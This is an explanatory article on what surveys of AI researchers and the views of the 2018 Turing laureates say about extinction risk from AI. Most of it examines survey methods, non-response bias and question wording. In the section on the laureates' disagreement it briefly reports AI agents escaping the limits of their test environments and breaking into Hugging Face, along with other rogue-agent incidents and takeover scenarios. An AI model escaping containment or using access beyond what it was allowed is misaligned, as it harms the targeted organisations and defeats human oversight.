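# Surveys of AI researchers or famous scientists as a guide to extinction risk from AI

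## The split among prizewinners and what surveys of researchers found

Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence kills every human. Many researchers also include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control over their future. There are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, so the public debate relies on expert opinion: interviews with famous scientists, open letters, and questionnaires sent to thousands of people who publish AI research. The best known of these questionnaires is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace leads at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023, a majority of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or something about as bad.

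### The 2018 Turing laureates

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's counterpart to the Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI systems. Hinton has since won a Nobel Prize too. The three disagree about how dangerous AI is, so expertise alone doesn't settle the question. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes LeCun as the only one of them who is not deeply concerned.

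Hinton is the one who gives a number, which Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports as a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. On 9 September 2026 the BBC programme *Newsnight* asked Hinton about a claim by Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years is more than 10%. According to an account by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), Hinton replied that 10% seemed not unreasonable and 1% would be silly, but that nobody really knows how to arrive at a sensible figure. Hinton also said that the likely window for such a disaster had shrunk from 30 to 50 years, to 10 to 20, and now to perhaps ten or less.

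The figure covers only the death of all humans, and Hinton does not present it as the result of any calculation. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that it was "not grounded on science", Hinton told the *Guardian* in an interview of 13 October that he was not predicting anything specific. Constantin reports that he was pointing to a serious risk, which he compared to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board. Hinton uses the number to argue for caution, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the true value is 8% or 20%. By early November he had gone further, though without offering a new estimate. In the Greek press, *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»* (Αρσενίου, 2026) reports his remark that humanity might have been better off if nobody had ever developed AI.

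Bengio's recent warnings are just as grave but less precise. In an interview with the news agency AFP, published in RTL Today as *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he described AI agents that break into companies, machines that manipulate voters, and a longer-term future in which AI no longer needs people to act in the physical world. In that last scenario, he said, "one extreme could be the destruction of humanity". He gave no probability, and he stressed that far smaller events, such as the shutdown of a banking system, would already be very serious. He issued a further warning on 24 November, which CBS News quoted in the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. These statements show that Bengio takes extinction seriously, but not whether he thinks it more or less likely than Hinton does.

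LeCun told Forlini in an interview of 1 October 2026 that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The "zero concerns" in the article's headline refer to a recent run of incidents with rogue AI agents. The Korean reporter 박 (2026) writes in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that eleven days later, in Seoul, LeCun dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction. He argued that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity, and that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful machine can appear overnight. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet aircraft. LeCun doesn't give a percentage either, but his answer to Forlini suggests one close to zero.

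LeCun and Hinton interpret the same events differently. In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI escaped their limits and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. LeCun attributes the episode to bad engineering, since the agents did what people had asked of them in test environments that failed to contain them. Hinton sees it as the arrival of rogue agents that talk to one another, which people dismissed as science fiction a few years ago. The two also disagree about whether people can rely on fixing faults as they appear. LeCun expects engineers to do this, as they did with aircraft. Hinton's reply, in effect, is that people have to survive a fault to fix it: "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance."

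An outsider can follow that exchange and still have no way to judge who is right. Credentials don't help, because all three won the same prize for the same work. They split two to one, but the views of three people selected for fame are a poor basis for a belief.

### Asking the whole field

Most people form their views on technical questions by deference, meaning they adopt the beliefs of people they judge to know more. This isn't foolish, and it is how nearly everyone comes to believe in plate tectonics. But deference requires choosing whom to defer to, and when famous scientists disagree, one natural proposal is to ask the field as a whole.

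Supporters of the proposal expect quite different answers. Tech Brew (2025) quotes a survey team who complained that the wide range of views among AI researchers is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam contrasts the headline warnings of AI "doomers" with a survey by a team at University College London, which approached more than 4,000 people, and answers the title's question with "our survey suggests not". The AI Impacts team reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from its own results. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conclude that many people across the research community, not just a few experts, are concerned about existential risk.

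Surveys of AI researchers mostly summarize their answers with a median or a mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, so half of the respondents gave that number or more. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. Suppose five researchers put the chance of extinction at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 16%, mostly because of one person's answer. If that person had said 20%, the mean would have dropped to about 7% and the median would not have changed. Real surveys of AI researchers have produced almost exactly this pattern, so a headline figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a median or a mean.

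Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom conducted the forerunner of the AI Impacts series, a poll, in 2012 and 2013. Respondents put the chance that human-level machine intelligence turns out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three.

### The AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. For 2023 the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR, which is the main reason the number of respondents nearly quadrupled. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the added venues held opinions similar to those of researchers from the original two.

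Two survey questions concern extinction. The value question asks respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" exists at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (the example given is human extinction). The extinction question asks directly for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. AI Impacts introduced this question in 2022 and has used slightly different versions of it, showing each respondent only one.

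| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Value question: median for "extremely good" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Value question: median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Value question: mean for "extremely bad" | – | 14% | 9% |
| Value question: share giving "extremely bad" at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
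| Extinction question: medians, by version | not asked | 5% or 10% | 5% or 10% |

The median estimate of disaster stayed at 5% between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, which is surprising because researchers came to expect much faster progress over the same period. In 2022 their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of being feasible by 2060. A year later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the date was 2047. The mean estimate of disaster fell, as fewer people gave high answers. The average probability of extremely good outcomes also fell slightly, so answers became less extreme in general.

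The 2022 results are less reliable than the 2023 results because fewer people answered. In 2022, 559 people answered the value question, and the two versions of the extinction question drew 149 and 162 answers. In 2023, the value question drew 2,704 answers, and the basic version of the extinction question alone drew 1,321. Much of what newspapers and campaigners repeated about "AI researchers" in late 2022 and early 2023 came from the smaller 2022 samples.

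The median estimate has varied between surveys. In 2019, a separate team asked 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML about the same five outcomes, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. In 2022, another team asked 327 researchers in computational linguistics whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and about 36% agreed. Grace and colleagues, who review both surveys, describe their own results as broadly in line with earlier surveys but acknowledge that those surveys differ substantially from each other.

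### How the 2023 answers spread

On the basic version of the extinction question in 2023, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. As in the example of the five researchers, a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean well above the median. People disagree about which figure should be the headline, but the gap itself shows that the answers do not cluster around any one value.

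Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, the level at which Hinton would refuse to board the bus. The share was 47% on the basic version and 51% when AI Impacts asked specifically about humans failing to control advanced AI, where the median rose to 10%. It was 41% on the remaining version. On the value question, 38% gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10%.

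On the value question, 42% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability below 5%, while 58% gave them at least 5%. Fewer respondents ruled them out altogether. Since 64% gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome, at most 36% can have given the extremely bad one zero, and the share is smaller if anyone ruled out only the good one.

A typical respondent to the 2023 survey looks less like Hinton or LeCun than like someone who expects AI to turn out well but doesn't rule out disaster. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% of these net optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at least a 5% chance. This group was about a third of the whole sample and over half of everyone who gave such outcomes 5% or more. Similarly, 59% of the net pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at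 least a 5% chance.

Other answers in the same survey weaken the case for reading the 5% as a sign of alarm. AI Impacts asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Of eleven worrying scenarios for the next thirty years, the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern; 73% said the same of AI that helps dangerous groups make weapons such as engineered viruses. As Grace and colleagues point out, these ratings combine how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be, so they can't be converted into probabilities. Still, 70% wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, up from 49% in 2016. That view is compatible with thinking that much of the public concern is misinformed.

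The researchers' answers cover the range of the laureates' views. Hinton's 10% is a little above the middle. Many respondents gave a figure near zero, which is what LeCun's remarks amount to, though a majority went higher. The comparison is rough, because the extinction question counts permanent disempowerment as well as death, whereas Hinton was talking about everyone being killed, and within a decade or a few decades. The researchers also answered between 5 and 24 October 2023, while the laureates were speaking three years later, after the Hugging Face break-in. Even so, neither Hinton nor LeCun is an outlier among the several thousand researchers, who are split in much the same way as the three laureates.

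### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 and said the results were coming soon, but the October 2025 journal article covers only 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey is therefore the latest in the series with detailed findings. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. This is a view about policy, which someone could hold whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%.

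## Who is asked and who answers

The AI Impacts median of 5% comes from people who publish at leading AI venues, and other groups give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment is before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. A month later Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience of a Harvard University talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Before the talk, the median answer among 89 attendees was in the 40–60% range.

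The three questions were similar but not identical. The summit's question covered extinction from any cause, whereas AI Impacts asks only about AI. Kestin and Soares borrowed the basic AI Impacts wording, but they told people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and they offered seven ranges instead of letting people enter any number. Those changes may explain some of the gap between 5% and 50%, but more of it probably comes from who took part. People who attend a lecture with that title, or devote a career to preventing disasters, have usually already decided that the danger is worth their time. At Harvard, people who had read little about the subject began with estimates about as high as everyone else's, so the audience apparently shared an interest in the danger rather than knowledge of it. After an hour of talk and discussion, the median had risen to the 60–80% range.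 Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did.

Published authors are also a selected group. Kestin and Soares point out that career choice may lower researchers' estimates, presumably because people who expect AI to end badly are less inclined to build it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objects that AI Impacts leaves out FAccT and AIES, which Mitchell considers the top venues for AI and ethics. The objection is fair if the aim is to hear from everyone who studies AI. But AI Impacts, unlike the summit poll and the Harvard poll, chooses whom to invite by a rule that doesn't depend on their views about extinction.

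### From a list of names to a sample

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names of people who had published at the six venues in the previous year. They found email addresses for 20,066 and wrote to all of them. Of these messages, 1,607 bounced or failed, leaving 18,459 working addresses. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the team contacted about 4,271 people for the 2022 survey. That survey was smaller partly because the team shared its list of authors with another survey project and took a random half.

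The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people would not decide whether to take part based on their opinions about danger. Curious recipients could still find out more, because the emails named some of the organisers and their institutions and linked to earlier surveys. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, describes varying the logos and affiliations on the 2022 invitations. One logo belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares heads and which argues that advanced AI threatens extinction. Every combination of logos had a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders. Grace concedes that this was not a careful experiment, but if a logo had strongly attracted worried researchers or strongly deterred sceptical ones, the response rates would probably have differed.

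In 2023 the team also tested whether payment would raise the response rate, offering $50 to a random 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including those initially offered nothing. The survey took about 16 minutes, so $50 was generous even for well-paid researchers. Everyone also received an advance announcement and at least four reminders.

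Of the people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. In 2022, 738 people (17%) did.

The University College London survey had a lower response rate, though how much lower depends on which responses are counted. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) drew on a wider population, which included social scientists who study AI and researchers in other fields who only apply it. The team emailed 99,516 randomly chosen people who had written preprints in four AI-related categories, offered no payment and sent two reminders. The survey was started by 7,595 people and completed by 5,318, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. Grace divides the number analysed by the number invited and puts the response rate at 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues count everyone who started and report 7.6%. Neither figure is directly comparable with the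 15%. If only finished questionnaires are counted, the rates are 14% for AI Impacts in 2023 and 5% for the London team.

### What a low response rate leaves open

Low response rates can cause non-response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from people who don't. In 2023, 57.8% of those who answered the value question gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5%. They made up less than 9% of everyone AI Impacts reached. Nobody knows how the 85% who did not respond would have answered.

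Grace (2024) presented the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. A commenter called lilly replied that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently. Lilly noted that leading medical journals, such as *JAMA*, ask for response rates above 60%. Grace asked where lilly had got the idea that many researchers are unconcerned, and why that source was less biased than a survey. Lilly cited conversations with two computer science professors, which are weaker evidence than 2,778 responses. But lilly's main point doesn't depend on those conversations, because a large bias in either direction remains possible with a response rate of 15%.

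Grace defends the response rate as normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, and the expected rate was around 10% for invitation lists of more than 20,000 people. This shows that the team did a competent job, but the people who answered may still not be typical, because a survey with a normal response rate can be biased.

Scientific American found two people who had declined the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused after reading the questions because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many researchers did the same, the survey would overstate concern. Mitchell ignores emails from strangers who want her to do more work. She suspects that this habit tilts the sample towards junior people, but that would distort the median only if senior researchers hold different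 views about the risk. Disapproval doesn't always stop people from answering. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, completed the survey and regretted it afterwards.

### The 3% charge

Of the roughly 4,271 people invited in 2022, 149 answered the basic version of the extinction question and another 162 answered the second version, for a total of 311, or 7%. The value question, which also mentions extinction, received 559 answers, or 13%. Some critics say that only about 3% of those invited answered an extinction question, presumably because they counted only the basic version, which gives 3.5%.

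AI Impacts puts most of its questions to random subsets of respondents to keep the survey short. The 149 people who answered the extinction question were assigned it at random, and most of the others were never asked it. Random assignment makes the group smaller without biasing it, though with 149 answers, chance alone can shift a percentage by about eight points either way. In 2023 nearly everyone received one of three versions of the question, and 2,637 people answered, 14% of those the team reached.

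The reply based on random assignment is stronger for the 2023 survey than for the 2022 one, because only 5% of respondents left before the end in 2023, compared with 27% in 2022. If unconcerned people were more likely to leave, random assignment would not have corrected for it. It also doesn't correct for bias in who started the survey.

### How much bias it would take

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered lilly by asking how large the bias might be. Suppose that a share *s* of respondents is concerned about extinction, and that concerned people are *r* times as likely to answer as everyone else. Then the true share of concerned people among those invited is

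*s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)).

If 400 of 1,000 respondents are concerned, *s* is 40%. If 30% of concerned people answer and 10% of the others do, *r* is 3. The 400 concerned respondents then represent about 1,333 concerned people on the invitation list, and the 600 others represent 6,000. The true share is 1,333 out of 7,333, or about 18%, less than half the published 40%.

Christiano used roughly this example and thought a threefold difference in response rates was implausible. The invitation mentioned only progress in AI, and people's views on one topic rarely affect so strongly whether they fill in a form. He guessed that the real effect was at most a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so a published 40% might really be 30% or 50%.

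The table applies the formula to 40%, which is close to the share of respondents who gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 10% chance, and to 57.8%, the share who gave at least a 5% chance on the value question. "Concerned" means giving at least 10% in the 40% column and at least 5% in the 57.8% column.

| How many times as likely concerned people are to answer | True share if 40% of respondents are concerned | True share if 57.8% of respondents are concerned |
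|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (they are less likely) | 50% | 67% |
| 1 (no bias) | 40% | 58% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 48% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 18% | 31% |

The right-hand column matters for the headline median, which is at least 5% as long as half of all researchers would give 5% or more. Setting the formula equal to one half and solving for *r* gives *s* / (1 − *s*), and the true median is below 5% if *r* is higher than that. With *s* at 57.8%, the threshold is 0.578 / 0.422, or about 1.37. Christiano regards a bias of 1.5 as quite possible, and that would be enough to bring the median below 5%.

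Such a bias would not mean that the field dismisses the risk, however. At a ratio of 1.5, 48% of researchers would still give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so the median would be only a little lower. At least 64% of respondents gave such outcomes some probability, so for the true median to be zero, people like them would have to be at least 1.8 times as likely to answer as people who rule such outcomes out. Non-response could therefore plausibly lower the median from at least 5% to a few per cent, but lowering it to zero would take a larger effect than Christiano expects.

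### Evidence about the people who stayed away

Grace has several pieces of evidence that the bias is small, the first of which is that few people gave up partway. About 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. In Grace's worst case, the least concerned 5% quit early and the least concerned 5% of the remainder skipped the extinction question. The median answer to that question would still be 5%, so sceptics can't have quit in large numbers when extinction came up.

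Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Suppose, unrealistically, that all 492 would have put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5%. Adding them would lower the share answering 5% or more from 58% to 49%, only just enough to bring the median below 5%.

Grace also argues that if sceptics don't quit when they reach the extinction questions, few sceptics can have skipped the survey because they expected those questions. This is less convincing, because someone who has already started, with $50 on offer, has a reason to continue that someone looking at an unopened email doesn't have. Roughly 15,000 people never opened the survey, and we can learn little about them from the completion rate.

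In 2024 the team gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't responded. Twelve people did, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Grace thinks it unlikely that as many as 10% of non-respondents decline for such reasons, and says that even then the effect would be small. The arithmetic supports the claim that the effect would be small. If 10% of the 2023 non-respondents were objectors who would all have answered below 5%, and the rest resembled the respondents, the true share at or above 5% would be 53%. About one non-respondent in six would have to be an objector to push it under half. Two of the twelve who replied is also one in six, but twelve replies are far too few to distinguish that rate from one in ten.

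Another check is to look at respondents who are unlikely to have taken part because of the topic. AI Impacts asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% said "a great deal", and those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as the whole sample. Committed worriers therefore can't account for the 5% median, since it remains when they are excluded. But this check doesn't cover people who have thought about the risk, find it silly and delete the email. It also doesn't rule out a milder effect among people with no special interest, since those who find the future of AI intriguing may be both more willing to answer and more inclined to imagine disaster.

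Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average invitee, so Mitchell was right that senior people respond less. People in Asia were 84% as likely to answer as the average invitee.

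These gaps seem to have had little effect on the median. The median answer to the extinction questions was 5% in both industry and academia. Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they were only about a tenth of the people on the list. Among respondents with more than 1,000 citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, slightly more than in the whole sample. The share was 48% among those with at least 20 years in their field. Respondents whose first degree was from Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, so if they are under-represented, the published figure is slightly too low.

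The comparison limits how much bias can come from gender, region, seniority or employer. It can't detect a difference in opinion between people who answer and people who match them on those traits but don't answer. Several of the demographic differences in response are larger than the 1.37 that would bring the median below 5%, so opinions about extinction could plausibly have an effect that large, although nobody has shown that they do.

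A direct test for nonresponse bias would be to pay a random group of invitees far more, raise their response rate well above 15% and see whether the median answer changes. Lilly suggested offering $100 to a smaller sample. Grace replied that the team had already tried $100 and that "if anything it lowered the response rate", which lilly found hard to believe. Grace still lists much higher payments among the ways the team could measure the bias.

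## What the questions ask and how wording changes the answers

Even if every researcher had answered, the meaning of the 5% would still depend on what AI Impacts asked.

The value question asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, whether or not they expect it. Its scale has five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad. The two extremes each come with an example (rapid growth in human flourishing, and human extinction) but no definition. Respondents therefore decide for themselves what else counts as extremely bad, and some may include a permanent worldwide dictatorship or a war that kills a billion people.

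The extinction question doesn't assume that such machines will ever exist, so someone who thinks they won't can give a lower answer. Its full phrase is "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has three versions, which differ in the cause and the time limit.

| What causes the outcome, and when | Answers in 2023 | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
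|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances", at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems", at any time | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The mean answer for "extremely bad" on the value question was 9%, lower than the 16.2% mean on the first version of the extinction question, even though the value question assumes powerful AI and lets people count other disasters. The format probably explains part of the gap. People answering the value question had to split 100% among five outcomes, so a higher number for the worst meant less for the other four. The extinction question asked only about extinction and didn't require that trade-off.

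### Extinction or disempowerment

The 5% figure from the 2023 survey covers both human extinction and machines permanently taking control. Someone who rules out extinction but sees a 5% chance of a permanent takeover gives the same answer as someone who sees a 5% chance that everybody dies. The headlines, as Scientific American summarised them, mentioned only extinction, reporting that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

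Grace explains that the team chose the broader phrase because it was interested in any outcome that is effectively the end of humanity. She acknowledges that the answers can't show how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, but sees some evidence that the share is low. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments, and AI researchers seem, anecdotally, to worry more about things other than extinction. Respondents might also disagree about whether "disempowerment" includes a world where people live comfortably while machines make every important decision.

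A respondent who answers consistently can't give extinction alone a higher probability than extinction or disempowerment, so the median for extinction alone would have been at most 5%. The economist Ezra Karger and colleagues asked about extinction alone in a 2022 forecasting tournament. According to Grace and colleagues, the AI experts in the tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. But those experts were a small group, chosen differently, and their forecasts covered a shorter period.

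### A part that came out likelier than the whole

The first version in the table covers human extinction caused by AI, while the second covers only cases where people lose control of the AI. The second can't be more probable than the first because it is part of it, yet the median answer to the second version was twice as high.

Each respondent saw only one version, so no one was being inconsistent. Chance differences between the randomly assigned groups could explain some of the gap, but the medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, so chance is not a very satisfying explanation. Naming a cause may also make a disaster easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely. When this leads people to rate a specific story as more probable than a general one, psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy.

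The doubling exaggerates the difference between the two versions. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median usually jumps straight from 5% to 10%. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more was 47% on the first version, which put the median at 5%, and 51% on the second, which put it at 10%. Two random groups of this size could differ by those four percentage points by chance.

When respondents answer in round numbers, the median can also stay the same while opinion changes. On the value question, the share answering 10% or more fell by ten percentage points between 2022 and 2023, but the median stayed at 5%. The same median across surveys is therefore weaker evidence of stable opinion than it looks.

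Grace uses the three versions to argue that the field's median for AI risk in general should be at least 5%. Every version had a median of 5% or more, and anyone who sees a 5% chance of disaster within 100 years, or of disaster through loss of control, must see at least a 5% chance of disaster happening at all. The argument holds provided that the wording hasn't inflated the answers to all three versions.

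### Two dates for nearly the same event

Wording had a much larger effect on the forecasts of when AI will overtake people. In 2023, AI Impacts asked when there would be high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task, and the 1,714 people who answered gave it an even chance by 2047. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the 774 who answered gave that an even chance by 2116.

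The dates for all tasks and all occupations were 69 years apart, though they ought to be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is particularly hard to automate may have led them to give a later date for all occupations.

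Forecasts for the same event also differed depending on whether respondents gave years or probabilities. Those who named the number of years until machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task gave a combined answer of 17 years. When others gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, their answers implied 34 years.

A change of wording moved these researchers' forecasts of AI progress by decades, even though they know far more about that subject than about human extinction. Their answers about extinction appear to vary less with wording, but AI Impacts tested smaller changes there. The three versions of the extinction question share most of their words, and all of them ask for a percentage.

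### Percentages and "1 in X"

Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described trying a more drastic change in an interview published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). His team recruited several hundred members of the public, all college graduates, through the online platform Prolific and asked them for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

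The team then asked the same people again, this time giving them examples of events with known probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asking for answers in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold drop. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million.

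The lower figures aren't necessarily better. In a follow-up, the team removed the rarest events from the list of examples, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger says these people may be bad at judging small probabilities, or may be trying to say that the risk is very low. The test also changed both the examples and the form of the answer. To find out which mattered, someone would have to show people the lightning example and still ask for a percentage, or ask for "1 in X" with only common events as examples.

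Grace doubts that the same thing happened in the AI Impacts surveys. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they too meant tiny numbers. Grace adds that only one study has found the effect, and that respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher figures than the rest.

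The first argument is weaker than it seems, because the same group gave a median of 5% in Karger's test and later gave 1 in 15 million. Those people probably had no definite figure in mind and said "5%" to mean "unlikely". Karger tells of a *New York Times* journalist who asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the chance that AI causes human extinction. Khan, who claimed to be an optimist on the subject, suggested about 15%.

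Grace's point about people who have thought a lot is stronger, since a figure someone has already considered should be harder to shift. But thinking about AI doesn't give anyone practice with very small probabilities. As of Karger's interview in September 2024, his team had not yet run the test on experts. If AI researchers' answers fell even a hundredfold, the median would be 1 in 2,000.

Researchers can test which question formats produce the most accurate answers by asking about causes of death with known statistics, such as lightning or bee stings. Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading such an experiment. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats do produce more accurate answers, though Karger didn't know whether the finding would hold up.

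### Objections to the questions themselves

Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take the 2023 survey, liked some of its questions. But he told Scientific American that the questions focus on how much people should worry instead of supporting a careful analysis of each risk. He objected in particular to questions that tell people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher expects. He said almost any result from those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

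This objection applies to the value question. It doesn't explain the headline figure, because respondents gave answers at least as high to the extinction question, which didn't require them to assume anything. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis. He is almost certainly right, because the whole survey took about 16 minutes and nobody asked them to justify their figures.

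Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part, objected that respondents had to speculate about extinction without knowing how it would happen, what the AI could do or when it would exist. He called such vague notions dangerous because people use them to draw attention away from more ordinary and urgent problems. The loss-of-control version of the question does name a mechanism, though only in very broad terms. Answers to it were slightly higher, but nobody knows how researchers would answer a question about a detailed scenario.

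Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. The survey also covers more ordinary dangers, and half of the respondents answered questions about problems such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. Grace has since added that policymakers can't avoid guessing about the future, and that the survey disproves the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The exact figure hardly matters for disproving that claim. Grace describes the forecasts as rough estimates and gives little reason to treat them as more than that.

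### Polls that ask something else

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London chose not to ask about probabilities. They argue that questions about the probability of a catastrophe "mask the uncertainty and diversity" normal in science, and that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. In June and July 2024 they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents wrote 3,718 answers in their own words, and the team sorted them by hand into about 50 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

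Existential risk made up 3.4% of the answers. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology and worry mainly about how people use it.

The 3% depends partly on how the team drew its categories. Another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control (making AI follow human values and instructions), and 1.0% concerned disempowerment. AI Impacts includes disempowerment in its extinction question and devotes one version to loss of control. Together the three categories cover at most 8.4% of answers, though some of the answers about control concerned much smaller failures. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason.

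A more basic limit is that each person could name only one worry. Only 0.9% named fraud and 1.2% named security, but that doesn't mean researchers think AI-assisted crime is unlikely. When the same survey let people choose several harms from a list, cybercrime was among the top three. The open question shows which worry comes to mind first, not how likely researchers think any harm is. It also hides disagreement because it doesn't record people's second and third worries.

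*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael et al., 2022) asked researchers in computational linguistics whether they agreed that an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is "plausible" this century. The 36% who agreed include people who agreed only weakly, and the percentage excludes anyone who felt too poorly informed or thought the question made no sense.

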